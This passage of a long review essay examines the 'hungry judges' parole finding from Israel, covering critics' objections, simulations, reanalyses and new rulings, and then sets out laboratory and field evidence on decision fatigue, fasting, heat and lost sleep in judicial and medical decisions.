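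Deferrals also have causes unrelated to a judge's energy, such as the late paperwork that Timor and Elisha described. If prisoners without lawyers were less likely to have their papers in order, and the board heard them last, deferrals would be more common at the end of a session even if the judge had not tired.

### The authors' reply

Danziger and colleagues replied in the same issue. They added legal representation to their data and reran every regression. Prisoners with lawyers did better, although the difference was not significant in every model. Case order and the meal break both still predicted the rulings. They pointed out that Weinshall-Margel and Shapard could not have run this test, because the order of the 227 new decisions was not recorded in their data.

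The most important part of the reply is that a case's position still mattered after the model included representation. If the order of represented and unrepresented prisoners were the whole explanation, the effect of position should have disappeared, as it would in the invented example. The simplest version of the objection therefore fails. The critics' evidence that unrepresented prisoners went last also came from interviews, because their new data could not show it.

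Danziger and colleagues had five days of records showing which prison people came from. On each day, people from the same prison appeared both before and after a break. Prison staff also confirmed in new interviews that lawyers were served in the order they arrived. Danziger and colleagues said this ruled out an ordering by prison, but that does not follow, because a board could take one prison at a time and still hear each prison's lawyers in order of arrival.

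The five days are better evidence, though they are only a tenth of the sample. They show that the boards did not always finish one prison's cases before a break. But Weinshall-Margel and Shapard claimed only that boards tried to, and boards that usually succeeded would still produce much of the pattern.

The original study also provides evidence against the prison explanation, because its two boards served four prisons between them. If each board served two and finished one before each break, the two prisons would fill only two sessions, so this practice could explain at most one of the day's two recoveries.

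Danziger and colleagues added that nothing about a prisoner's prison predicts a decline within a session. This is true, but the critics' argument does not require prisoners from some prisons to have weaker cases. The change of prison matters because it restarts the queue.

Danziger and colleagues' answer about lawyers with several clients is stronger. They found 39 instances in which a lawyer represented two prisoners on the same day and four in which a lawyer represented three, for a total of at most 90 prisoners, or about 8% of the rulings. Lawyers who put their best clients first could not have produced such large changes across the whole sample. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had found more shared lawyers. Danziger and colleagues attributed the difference to having excluded cases from their own sample that the two sides had already settled.

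They also repeated the analysis without deferrals, this time including legal representation, and again found that order and the meal break predicted the rulings. They accepted that conduct in prison matters to the board but said it could not explain the pattern because it does not determine the order. This assumes part of what was in dispute, because conduct could be correlated with order without directly determining it, for example if well-behaved prisoners were more likely to have lawyers who arrived early.

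### What the reply left out

The reply contains no new estimates of the effect's size, so, as Chatziathanasiou objects, Danziger and colleagues did not report whether the effect shrank when they controlled for representation. They called order a "robust" predictor, but a statistically significant effect can shrink a great deal and remain significant. In the regression with a = −0.217, the estimate is more than nine times its standard error of 0.023. If controlling for representation halved the estimate and left the standard error unchanged, the effect would still be highly significant. But over ten places, the prisoner's chance would fall from 65% to 39%, rather than to 17%.

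They also did not report how many of their prisoners lacked a lawyer or where in the sessions those prisoners appeared. These figures would have directly tested the critics' main factual claim. They did not give the success rates without deferrals either, so readers cannot compare them with the critics' 75% and 42%.

Chatziathanasiou's conclusion that there is no hungry judge effect is too strong to draw from this exchange. Chatziathanasiou also cites Glöckner's simulations, in which a decline appears without fatigue because favourable rulings take longer. The critics showed that the order was probably not random and that the headline figures exaggerate the decline, but not that the decline disappears among comparable prisoners. The reply, despite its omissions, is some evidence that it does not. Meier and colleagues, who include two of the three original authors, report a similar but weaker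 pattern in newly collected cases.

How the boards ordered their cases remains uncertain. The critics' interviewees said cases were arranged by prison and by whether the prisoner had a lawyer. But according to the original study, cases were heard in order of arrival, and officials later told Meier and colleagues that the order was random. Practice may have varied between boards or over time. A direct test would use only prisoners from a single prison who had lawyers, on days when the judge took a break partway through that prison's cases. If the last few prisoners before the break did much worse than the first few after it, a change of prison or lack of a lawyer could not explain the difference.

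## Simulations, model tests and new cases from the same Israeli boards

In 2016, Glöckner used a computer simulation to show that the success rate could have fallen during a session even if the Israeli boards had heard each day's cases in random order and no judge had got tired. Other researchers have since tested the depletion hypothesis on the original 1,112 rulings, and two of the original authors have helped analyse a new set of rulings from the same setting.

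### A judge who watches the clock

Glöckner's simulated judge makes no errors and never tires. The computer generated 10,000 cases in random order and marked 36% of them as deserving a favourable ruling, the same share as in the real data. It also gave each case a length, averaging 7.37 minutes for favourable rulings and 5.21 for unfavourable ones, as in the real hearings, with random variation around each average. The judge sits for up to an hour at a time and knows roughly how long the next case will take. If that case would run past the hour, the judge takes a break and hears it first in the next session.

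Long cases, which are more often favourable, therefore tend to be missing from the end of a session. This distortion is called *selective dropout*. When five minutes remain in the simulation, 12% of favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. The second row of the table applies those percentages to 1,000 waiting cases.

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Share favourable |
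|---|---|---|---|
| All waiting cases | 360 | 640 | 36% |
| Fit into five minutes | 43 | 294 | 13% |
| Fit, if lengths vary more widely | 136 | 353 | 28% |

The share of favourable rulings falls from 36% to 13%, even though the judge decides every case correctly. The size of the fall depends on how much the lengths of cases vary. This version used a standard deviation of two minutes, but the real figure was about five. Glöckner also ran a version with a skewed distribution that comes closer to the real spread. The settings of that version imply that the share falls only to 28% (third row).

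Postponing a long case also raises the success rate at the start of the next session. Favourable cases take up about 44% of the judge's time, because they contribute 2.65 minutes (0.36 × 7.37) to the average case length of 5.99 minutes. A case that would run past the end of the hour therefore has about a 44% chance of being favourable, which is close to the simulation's starting success rate of roughly 45%.

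Late positions in the queue have a low success rate for a related reason. About ten cases of average length fit in an hour, so a session that reaches a 13th case must consist mostly of short ones, which are more often refusals. The psychology blog Mind Hacks, in *rational judges not extraneous factors in decisions* (2016), notes the same pattern in the original graph. The simulated decline became steeper when Glöckner also left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done.

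### How much the simulation explains

The simulation assumes that the judge can roughly estimate how long the next case will take. Glöckner suggests that a real judge could guess from the amount of paper, the kind of request or the presence of a lawyer. But Danziger and colleagues reported that judges learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared, and Glöckner concedes that the assumption is fairly strong.

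In a second simulation, the judge stops only after a case has run past the time limit, and the decline in favourable rulings disappears. A decline of about 15 percentage points returns if the researcher omits the last 5% of cases and adds a slight correlation (0.10) between each ruling and the one before it. The case that overruns is more likely to be a long, favourable one, and it is often among those omitted.

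Glöckner estimated that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points, but listed several things it could not explain well. The real success rate started at 65%, not 45%. It was also high at the start of the day, when a case postponed from the previous session would have had to wait for another day and probably another panel. The real decline was smoother than the simulated one, which dropped sharply at the beginning and end of a session and was flatter in between.

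The simulation's rules also keep the success rate within each session level after the first case, which makes the account easier to test. Whether a set of cases fits into an hour depends on their total length, which does not change with their order. In a simulated session that ends after ten cases, the tenth is therefore exactly as likely to be favourable as the second. Only the first case differs, because the judge postponed it for being long. The graph still slopes downwards because its late positions come only from sessions full of short cases.

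Under these rules, the first three cases of a session would succeed about 39% of the time and the last three about 36%. The real gap among prisoners with similar records was far larger (33–63% against 9–27%). Selective dropout can therefore explain much of the graph's shape, but very little of the difference between the start and end of a session.

### Is the effect too large to be psychological?

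The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued in *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (Nautilus, 2017) that no psychological process could produce an effect as large as the one in the graph, and that psychologists should stop teaching and citing the finding.

The argument uses Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Researchers can convert a change in success rates into d by multiplying the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π, or about 0.55. Glöckner had calculated that a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to an odds ratio of 35 and a d of 1.96. Lakens compares this with the difference in height between 21-year-old men and women in the Netherlands, which is about 13 centimetres and also has a d of about 2.

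Lakens found few effects of this size in a large review of psychological research, and most of those were close to tautologies. One was that a jury usually reaches the verdict that most jurors favoured at the start (d = 1.62). If hunger impaired thinking so severely, he wrote, society would already be organised around it. Schools would not teach and surgeons would not operate in the hour before lunch, and driving then would be illegal.

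The comparison is a good reason to doubt the headline figures, but d is much smaller when the decisions are counted differently. Excluding the latest positions, the fall from 65% to 20% gives a d of 1.1. Excluding deferrals, the fall from 75% to 42% gives a d of about 0.8. These effects are still large for psychology, but below the range that Lakens calls impossible.

A large d also need not mean a large change in the judge. Suppose a board scores prisoners' merits from 0 to 100, and its applicants are spread evenly between 45 and 55. If the judge raises the passing score from 47 to 53, the release rate falls from 80% to 20%. If the applicants were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the same change would lower the rate only from 53% to 47%. Parole hearings could magnify a modest psychological effect if many applicants were close to the borderline.

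Lakens's argument is strongest against the claim that depletion alone caused the order effect, especially since laboratory experiments have found that depletion has small effects at most. It does not count against an order effect with several causes, some unrelated to the judge's mental state. A reader of Lakens's original blog post suggested one such cause, doubting that the order of cases was random and mentioning starting with the best or easiest work when grading several classes.

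Lakens also objects that people often feel sluggish after lunch, which is hard to reconcile with judges performing better then. But the study measured how often judges ruled for prisoners, not how well they decided, and a sluggish judge could still rule for prisoners more often.

### Does granting parole tire a judge?

Danziger and colleagues proposed that granting parole takes more mental effort than refusing it. If so, a judge who has just granted parole should be more depleted, and less likely to grant the next request, than one who has just refused. They did not discuss this prediction, which allows a more direct test of depletion.

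Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, checked this using the original rulings, which they obtained from Jonathan Levav, one of the 2011 authors. Glöckner had not been able to use the rulings because the people who had given Levav and his co-authors access did not allow them to share the data, though they were willing to.

The analysis used a logistic regression like the original one but added the number of grants so far in the session as a factor. Each place further down the queue lowered the log odds of a favourable ruling by 0.42. Each earlier grant in the session raised them by 0.36, with a standard error of 0.07.

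Suppose the first prisoner of a session has a 65% chance of having a request granted. If the judge grants it, a similar prisoner in second place has a chance of about 64%, because the two effects nearly cancel out. If the judge refuses, the second prisoner's chance is 55%. After five grants in a row, the sixth prisoner's chance is 58%, and after five refusals it is 19%. If granting parole is the more tiring decision, the chance should instead fall further after grants than after refusals.

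The same pattern appeared in all 15 original models that included the share of earlier grants. Danziger and colleagues used it to argue against the quota explanation, but did not discuss the difficulty it creates for the depletion explanation.

One defense of the depletion hypothesis is that judges may tire at different rates. Suppose that judge A's grant rate falls from 60% to 50% over a session while judge B's falls from 60% to 10%. Late in the session, A has made more grants than B and is also more likely to make another. Researchers whose model assumes the same decline for both judges will wrongly attribute A's higher rate to the earlier grants.

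To allow for this, Daljord and colleagues also estimated separate effects for each judge. The average effect of an earlier grant fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The effect was clearly positive for two of the eight judges and slightly negative for three, though those three estimates were imprecise. Only one judge's rulings fitted all the predictions of the hypothesis, including a decline during sessions and a recovery after breaks. Two judges showed no clear decline. With so few rulings per judge, these results are weak evidence about any individual, but they make it less likely that the same process affected all the judges.

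The other defence is that the order of cases may not have been random. Daljord and colleagues assumed that it was. If strong cases were grouped together, perhaps because they shared a prison or a lawyer, one grant would tend to follow another even if each grant tired the judge. Their estimate of the effect of order stayed at −0.42 whether or not they controlled for the prisoner's offence, record and other characteristics. This suggests that cases were not sorted much by those characteristics, but the controls did not include whether the prisoner had a lawyer.

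If the order of cases was close to random, their result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that granting parole in particular tires judges. Judges might still tire from deciding cases of any kind, and then rely more on first impressions. But Daljord and colleagues warn that this theory is hard to refute, because relying on first impressions could also have made judges more generous as the session went on.

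### New rulings from the same boards

In 2025, Meier and colleagues reported a new analysis of hearings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. They began with 2,360 cases before nine judges and removed 779 postponements, 91 cases in which the two sides had already agreed and 454 that did not concern a new parole request. After further exclusions, mostly for missing or contradictory records and very long prison sentences, 804 rulings remained. Judges granted parole in 58% of them.

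The grant rate fell from about 60% early in a session to around 30% late in it, which gives a d of about 0.7. Elsewhere in the paper, Meier and colleagues describe the advantage of an early hearing as up to 20 percentage points. The late estimates rest on few cases, so the average decline per place is a better guide than either figure:

| What the comparison allows for | Change in grant rate per place |
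|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.13 points |
| Judge, session and day of the week, each combined with whether the prisoner had a lawyer | −1.67 points |
| These, plus the prisoner's offence, record and other characteristics | −1.38 points |

With all the controls, prisoners ten places further back had a grant rate about 14 percentage points lower (plus or minus roughly six points), an effect size of about d = 0.3. In the 2011 regression, the same ten places lowered a prisoner's chance of a grant from 65% to 17%.

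Excluding postponements partly explains the smaller effect, because judges also postponed more decisions late in a session. When Meier and colleagues added 214 postponed cases and counted them as refusals, the decline grew from 1.38 to 1.61 points per place, still much less than in the original study.

The decline is unlikely to be due to chance. Meier and colleagues randomly reshuffled the order of cases 500 times and repeated the analysis each time. The t-value, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, was 4.3 for the true order. Its absolute value exceeded 2.9 in only 1% of the reshuffled versions.

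### Lawyers at the front of the queue

The new data confirm part of the objection that Weinshall-Margel and Shapard raised in 2011. The share of prisoners with a lawyer fell by about three percentage points with each place in the queue, and 73% of prisoners with a lawyer obtained parole, compared with 46% of those without. The uneven distribution of lawyers could therefore lower the parole rate by about 0.8 points per place (0.03 × 27), which is more than a third of the raw decline of 2.13 points.

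Legal representation cannot account for the rest of the decline. Meier and colleagues found a decline of 1.65 points per place among prisoners with lawyers and 1.25 among those without. The decline also persisted when they weighted the cases so that lawyers were equally common among the first three cases and the later ones.

The 2011 reply left out estimates of this kind, though these cover a different set of rulings. Both sides were partly right. Prisoners with lawyers did tend to come first, but a substantial order effect remained among prisoners with the same kind of representation.

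### Does time management explain the new cases?

Meier and colleagues also tested Glöckner's account. If judges saved long cases for after the break, early cases should have taken longer than late ones. But each later place in the queue added only 0.04 minutes to a case, with a standard error of 0.16. Controlling for the length of the previous case also barely changed the decline.

Dropping cases from the beginning or end of each session made more difference. The decline was 0.94 points per place without the first three cases and 0.90 without the last three. Meier and colleagues stress that these estimates are still sizeable, but both are about a third smaller than the main one, and the 0.94 estimate is just barely consistent with no decline. Part of the pattern may therefore come from what happens close to breaks.

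A better test of Glöckner's account compares only cases that the same judge heard in the same session, which removes the distortion from combining long and short sessions. Under the simulation's rules, only the first case should then have an advantage. In a ten-case session, an eight-point advantage would produce an average decline of about 0.4 points per place. Meier and colleagues made this comparison and found a decline of 1.65 points per place, with a margin of error of about one point. Selective dropout is therefore unlikely to explain most of the decline in the new data.

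The new cases also help to interpret Daljord and colleagues' result. A prisoner's chance of a grant was higher when the judge had already granted a larger share of that day's requests, but the immediately preceding ruling made little difference. The chance was 3.5 points higher after a grant than after a refusal, with a margin of error of almost six points. Grants therefore seem to cluster by day more than from one case to the next, as they would if some days brought stronger applicants. Such clustering would not be evidence for or against depletion.

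The decline also differed between groups of prisoners. Among the 472 whose files had information about their conduct in prison, the grant rate fell by 2.05 points per place. Among the 332 without such information, it fell by only 0.36 points, indistinguishable from zero. Recorded facts and the other controls predicted outcomes much more accurately in the second group, so order may matter mainly when the file leaves the judge with a real choice. However, Meier and colleagues divided the sample in several ways, so the contrast could be partly luck.

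### How the cases got their order

These checks cover only what the researchers recorded. If prisoners with missing paperwork or poor expert reports tended to come later, the grant rate would still fall. Meier and colleagues calculated that unrecorded differences would need to be more than three times as important as the recorded ones to explain the whole effect. That calculation is reassuring only if the recorded facts are a good guide to the unrecorded ones. The records covered offences and sentences well, but did not include pending charges or what anyone said at the hearing.

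Sources give three accounts of how the boards ordered their cases. The 2011 study said the order depended on when lawyers arrived, and officials later described it as random. *Early Release and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and Meier, 2020), an earlier version of the new analysis, says the order followed the arrival of vans from the prisons, with some allowance for when lawyers arrived. The 2025 version mentions late vans and lawyers only as occasional disruptions to a random order.

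If prisoners were heard in the order their vans arrived, those from the same prison would often have appeared together, much as the 2011 critics claimed. A random order would have spread prisoners with lawyers evenly through the queue, but their share fell too steadily for chance to explain, so something else must have affected the order, even if officials believed they were assigning places at random.

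The new study is not fully independent of the old one either. Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim, formerly Avnaim-Pesso, co-wrote both. The 2020 version says that an attorney who did not know the research question collected the data, but its acknowledgements thank Avnaim-Pesso for collecting them. She had co-written the 2011 study, so the statement may mean only that she did not know the new study would examine reoffending. The 2025 version, which adds her as an author, omits the statement.

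The researchers signed a confidentiality agreement with the courts and cannot distribute the data, so outsiders cannot easily check how they coded the files. The new rulings make it less likely that the original decline was a fluke, but they come from the same setting as the old ones, so any hidden sorting of cases in the boards' routine could affect both sets of data. A board elsewhere that set the order of its cases by a documented lottery would provide a much better test.

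### Did early release keep people out of prison?

Meier and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether parole affects reoffending. In their data, 37% of prisoners granted parole later returned to prison, compared with 50% of those who served their full terms. Because boards try to release the people least likely to reoffend, their choices could explain some or all of that gap.

They used the order of cases as an *instrumental variable*, something that changes whether people receive a treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. The draw in the imagined lottery for lawyers is an example. Similarly, if a prisoner's place in the queue is random, it can affect reoffending only by changing whether the judge grants parole.

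Each place further back in the queue lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points and raised the chance of returning to prison by 2013 by 0.89 points. Dividing 0.89 by 1.38 gives 0.64, so parole reduced the chance of returning to prison by an estimated 64 points for prisoners whose release depended on their place in the queue. The method also assumes that a later place never improves a prisoner's chance of parole. The grant rate fell with later places in nine of the ten subgroups that Meier and colleagues examined, and the increase in the tenth was small enough to be due to chance.

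The estimate is too large to take literally. Parole could lower the return rate by 64 percentage points only if at least 64% of these prisoners would have returned without it. But only half of those who served their full terms returned, and borderline applicants should be less likely to return than prisoners whom any judge would refuse. The margin of error runs from about 13 points to more than 100, so the data are compatible with a far smaller benefit.

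The same result could also occur if riskier prisoners tended to be heard later for reasons missing from the records. Judges would then grant parole less often to prisoners heard later, and more of those prisoners would return to prison, even if parole made no difference. If, for example, this sorting accounted for 0.5 of the 0.89 points, the remaining 0.39 points would imply a benefit of 28 points (0.39 ÷ 1.38) instead of 64. Meier and colleagues found that some benefit would remain if up to a third of the 0.89 points had nothing to do with parole, but they could not show that the true share was that small.

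Evidence from the United States suggests the opposite. *Parole Supervision on the Margins* (LaForest-Tucker, 2024) used the nearly random assignment of interviewers to parole hearings in Pennsylvania and found that borderline applicants who obtained parole at first reoffended more than those who left prison later, though both groups were about equally likely to find work. A Georgia study cited by Meier and colleagues found that leaving prison a month earlier raised the chance of returning within three years by 1.3 percentage points.

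Local conditions could explain part of the disagreement. Israeli prisons at the time were badly overcrowded and offered little rehabilitation, so an extra few months inside may have done more harm there. Israeli parolees had to report to the police only once a month, and closer supervision in Pennsylvania could have led to more recorded violations among people released early, even if they behaved no worse.

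## Experiments and natural experiments on hunger, fatigue and mood

If tiredness or hunger cut the share of prisoners' requests that Israeli parole boards granted from about 65% to nearly zero within a session, similar effects should be easy to find in laboratories, hospitals and other courts.

### Depletion in the laboratory

Psychologists usually test depletion with two tasks in a row. One group begins with a task that takes self-control and the other with an easier version, then both do a demanding second task. If self-control draws on a limited resource, the first group should do worse on the second task.

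In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same test of this kind on 2,141 people, following a plan registered in advance. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* reports a combined effect of d = 0.04, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.15. The true effect could therefore be zero and is unlikely to be much above 0.15.

A later test with different tasks, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), found a slightly larger effect. Twelve laboratories tested 1,775 people, who first did the Stroop task, which requires naming the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word itself, and then had to look away from a target on a screen. An earlier experiment with these tasks had found a medium-sized effect, but the 12 laboratories found only d = 0.10. The figure rose to 0.16 when the researchers left out people who might have answered the second task at random.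 That exclusion is debatable because depletion is supposed to change performance on the second task.

Even an effect size of 0.16 would lower a 65% chance of parole only to about 58%. But laboratory tasks last minutes and a judge may hear cases for hours, so evidence from people at work is more relevant to parole.

### Decision fatigue at work

Researchers who study this outside the laboratory usually call it decision fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including 13 on healthcare, five on finance and only two on the courts. In the largest finance study, which used 605,835 earnings forecasts, analysts who issued many forecasts in a day became less accurate and relied more on shortcuts. Studies have found that doctors prescribe more antibiotics and opioids later in the day. At one orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled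 operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift but only 20% of the last.

These findings support decision fatigue less strongly than they seem to, because what counts as the easy choice differs between studies. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* explains that researchers treat an antibiotic prescription as easy because it satisfies the patient and keeps the appointment short. For the surgeons, the easy choice was to do less, and for parole judges it was to refuse. A researcher who decides which option is easy after seeing the data can present a change in either direction as fatigue.

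*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) was designed to remove this freedom. One of the researchers had also worked on the study of surgeons. The team explored 203,100 older cases from a Swedish medical telephone service, then wrote down their predictions and methods, and a journal accepted the plan before they had access to the new data. Those data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, who rated how urgently each caller needed to see someone in person. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings, as the safer choice, and would more often give their usual rating for that kind of complaint.

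The better of their two tests compared nurses on the morning and afternoon shifts between one and five in the afternoon, when the shifts overlapped. The morning nurses had by then worked for six and a half hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for just over half an hour and taken four. Both groups received calls from the same pool of patients, more or less at random. The second test compared calls just before a break with calls just after it, in runs where a nurse took at least five calls on each side of the break with little pause between calls.

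| Comparison | Higher urgency ratings (d) | Odds of the nurse's usual rating |
|---|---|---|
| End of one shift against start of another | 0.05 (0.00 to 0.10) | 1.07 times (0.94 to 1.20) |
| Before a break against after it | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 0.91 times (0.77 to 1.06) |

If fatigue had the expected effect, the numbers would be positive in the first column and above 1 in the second. The estimates around breaks are in the opposite direction, and those from the overlapping shifts are very small.

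The study is less decisive than it first appears. Its main test of urgency ratings used only 9,648 calls in the overlapping shifts and 3,794 around breaks. Andersson and colleagues also calculated that their results were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. That ratio depends on the effect sizes they considered possible, which included differences of ten points or more on a scale from 0 to 4. If they had instead expected differences of about a tenth of a point, the urgency ratings would have favoured a small fatigue effect by roughly three to one in the overlapping shifts and counted against it by about five to one around breaks.

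The margins of error are a better guide, and they still count against a large effect. The upper limit in all four tests corresponds to a d of about 0.10 or less, and the study could have detected a change half the size of the surgeons'. However, software guided the nurses' questions, which may leave less room for fatigue to affect decisions than a parole judge's discretion does, and nobody measured how tired the nurses felt.

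In the Swedish data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around eight in the morning, 19.3% around six in the evening and 21.1% around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this rise, which resembles decision fatigue, probably reflects who calls at different hours, for example once local clinics have closed. Similar differences between cases could affect the Israeli boards' results, because prisoners with lawyers tended to be heard first.

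### Judges who fast

Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023), in *Ramadan Fasting Increases Judicial Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India*, found that Muslim judges convicted less often during Ramadan, when observant Muslims neither eat nor drink between dawn and sunset. This result, from about half a million criminal cases before 10,000 judges, is the opposite of what we would expect if hunger made judges harsh.

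Mehmood and colleagues compared longer Ramadan fasts with shorter ones, because comparing Ramadan with other months would mix the effect of fasting with everything else that changes during the month. Ramadan moves through the seasons from year to year, and on the same day the fast can be up to two hours longer in one Indian district than in another. Muslim judges were about 10% more likely to acquit with each additional hour of fasting, an increase of four percentage points in Pakistan and seven in India. Longer fasts had no such effect on non-Muslim judges, whose cases were randomly assigned in the same way. Day length did not predict acquittals outside Ramadan either.

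The extra acquittals do not seem to have been careless. Among appealed cases, each additional hour of fasting lowered the chance of reversal by about one percentage point. Defendants were also no more likely to reappear in a new criminal case. However, Mehmood and colleagues traced defendants by name, so false matches could have hidden a small increase.

Wu (2026), in *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction of "Ramadan Fasting Increases Leniency in Judges"*, reran the analysis and obtained the same figures. The Pakistani result held with different control variables but lost statistical significance when Wu allowed for similarities among cases in the same month. Wu still calls the finding robust. The exception matters because judges across Pakistan fast for similar hours in any given month, so thousands of rulings may amount to only a few dozen independent observations, one for each Ramadan.

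Fasting in Ramadan also involves prayer and self-restraint, and one of the researchers compared its spirit of clemency to Christmas in an interview for *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023). The Pakistani judges Mehmood spoke to all agreed that during Ramadan "we are too lenient". In India, the leniency seemed to last for several months after the fast, which hunger could not explain, although that estimate is imprecise. The study therefore shows little about ordinary hunger before lunch, except that a religious ritual can outweigh any harshness such hunger causes.

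### When a judge compares cases

Judges may also treat late cases differently because they remember the earlier ones. *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects in High-Stakes Legal Decisions* (Plonsky, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that asylum judges became more lenient as they worked through a sequence of cases, the reverse of the Israeli pattern. The increase in leniency was stronger among experienced judges and persisted over breaks, whereas fatigue should fade after a rest.

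Their explanation is that judges want to be consistent, or at least to look consistent to anyone who might examine their rulings. An applicant who is refused asylum has a reason to challenge the decision and can point to a similar person who succeeded, whereas one who is granted it has no reason to complain.

Suppose a judge privately scores asylum claims from 0 to 100 and normally grants those that score at least 60. Early on, the judge grants a claim that scores 57 because the applicant is unusually sympathetic. A later applicant who scores 58 could now object to a refusal, so the judge grants that claim too. As the sequence goes on, the weakest successful claim can get weaker but not stronger, so the standard drifts down, and a lunch break doesn't reset it because the earlier rulings still stand.

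The mechanism could also make a judge stricter, if the people most likely to examine the rulings preferred refusals. A parole board might behave this way if it worried more about criticism from newspapers than about complaints from prisoners. But the Israeli judges should then have kept getting stricter after the break, whereas their rate of favorable rulings recovered.

Asylum judges also seem to lean against whatever they decided last. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, attribute this to the mistaken belief that a run of similar outcomes is due to end, as when a gambler expects tails after three heads. A judge who has just granted asylum may feel that the next claim is probably a weak one. Their estimates grow as the comparison narrows to cases where such a belief should matter most:

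| Comparison | Change in the chance of asylum |
|---|---|
| Previous ruling a grant, not a refusal | −0.5 points |
| Same, without judges who nearly always grant or refuse | −1.1 points |
| Same, with both cases on one day | −1.6 points |
| Same, with both cases also of the same type | −3.3 points |
| Last two rulings both grants, not both refusals | −5.5 points |

Type of case here means whether the applicant came forward to ask for asylum or sought it to avoid deportation. The 3.3-point estimate implies that judges refused 1.6% of cases purely because of the gambler's fallacy, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Does the Gambler's Fallacy Appear in Real-World, High-Stakes Decision Making?* Past decisions influenced experienced judges less, possibly because they were more confident, according to ABA Journal's *Gambler's fallacy affects immigration judges, study says*.

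Chen and colleagues could not completely rule out the alternative explanation that an ordinary claim looks worse just after a strong one, though this would be equally unfair to the applicant.

This tendency makes a grant less likely after a grant and more likely after a refusal. These effects largely cancel out over a session, so they could not produce a steady decline like the one in Israel. The newer Israeli rulings also showed no sign of this tendency.

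### Hot weather

In *Temperature and Decisions*, Heyes and Saberian (2019) appeared to show that American asylum judges were harsher on hot days. They estimated that a rise of 10°F (5.6°C) reduced favourable rulings by 6.55%, or about 1.1 percentage points, even though the judges sat in air-conditioned rooms. They suggested that heat affects mood and the willingness to take risks. The finding passed several checks. For instance, the effect nearly vanished when they used the temperature from the day before or after the ruling instead.

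The legal scholar Holger Spamann re-examined the data in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"* (2022) and found several errors. Heyes and Saberian had counted withdrawn or abandoned applications, 27% of the total, as refusals by the judge. They had also averaged the temperature over the working day in Greenwich time instead of local time, used the weather of Arlington, Texas, for the court in Arlington, Virginia, and mistaken the date on which a judge closed a case for the date of the hearing. Correcting these errors shrank the estimate by two thirds and left it indistinguishable from zero. In a much larger set of cases, from 1990 to 2019, grants were slightly more common on hotter days.

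In *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"*, Heyes and Saberian (2022) accepted several corrections and agreed that the result did not extend to other decades. But when they excluded Chinese applicants, they again found an effect of nearly the original size for 2000 to 2004. They justified the exclusion by arguing that judges decided many of these applicants' cases under special rules for people fleeing forced sterilisation or abortion.

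Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, reviewed the dispute as a judge would and sided with Spamann. One judge granted none of the Chinese applicants' claims and another granted 90%, though judges should have agreed about these applicants if the special rules had left little discretion. Using Heyes and Saberian's own method, Roodman also found that heat appeared to make judges markedly more generous to Chinese applicants, which is hard to explain if judges had little discretion.

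The dispute bears directly on parole, because Heyes and Saberian had also reported that hot weather reduced parole grants in California. Roodman obtained the records for the following four years and applied the same method. The table gives the change in grant rate for each additional 10°F, with the margin of error:

| Decisions | Years | Change in grant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum, original analysis | 2000–04 | −1.1 points (± 0.5) |
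| Asylum, corrected, without Chinese applicants | 2000–04 | −1.0 points (± 0.9) |
| Asylum, Spamann's larger sample | 1990–2019 | +0.3 points (± 0.3) |
| California parole, original analysis | 2012–15 | −1.6 points (± 0.9) |
| California parole, corrected | 2012–15 | −3.6 points (± 1.7) |
| California parole, Roodman's test | 2016–19 | −0.4 points (± 1.5) |

Roodman's test clearly contradicts the corrected parole estimate of 3.6 points but does not rule out the original estimate of 1.6 points, so a small effect on parole remains possible. Spamann's analysis of 471,897 federal sentencing decisions also found no effect of temperature.

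Roodman concludes that the only plausible explanation for the asylum result is filtration, in which researchers and journals are more likely to pursue and publish striking findings than dull ones. Heyes and Saberian's checks could not guard against this. If chance made judges look harsher on hot days, shifting the weather data by a day would remove the pattern just as it would remove a real effect.

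Evidence from other places is mixed. Roodman cites a study of criminal cases in New South Wales that found essentially no effect of heat. He also cites a Texas study in which judges dismissed fewer cases and imposed longer sentences on days above 90°F, and a study in India in which convictions became more likely with heat. Those studies need the same scrutiny before anyone treats heat as a general influence on judges.

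### Lost sleep

Many people are short of sleep on the Monday after clocks go forward in spring. Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017) used this as a natural experiment on American federal judges between 1992 and 2003. They estimated that sentences on these "sleepy Mondays" were about 5% longer (three months on a five-year sentence) than on the Mondays just before and after. If judges sentenced alike on all three Mondays, a difference this large would arise by chance only once in 200 tries.

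Spamann (2018), in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*, found that Cho and colleagues' published result came from a different statistical model from the one their article described. The model they described was better in principle, but its estimate was not statistically significant. The estimate from the model they actually used was not significant either, once Spamann accounted for judges first deciding whether to send someone to prison at all. Records from 2004 to 2016 showed no evidence of the effect.

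Cho and colleagues themselves noted that the effect was not significant without their control variables. Controls can make an estimate more precise, so this alone does not discredit the result. But the clock change should not affect which defendants come up for sentencing, so a large effect should have been visible in the unadjusted averages.

### What size of effect is plausible

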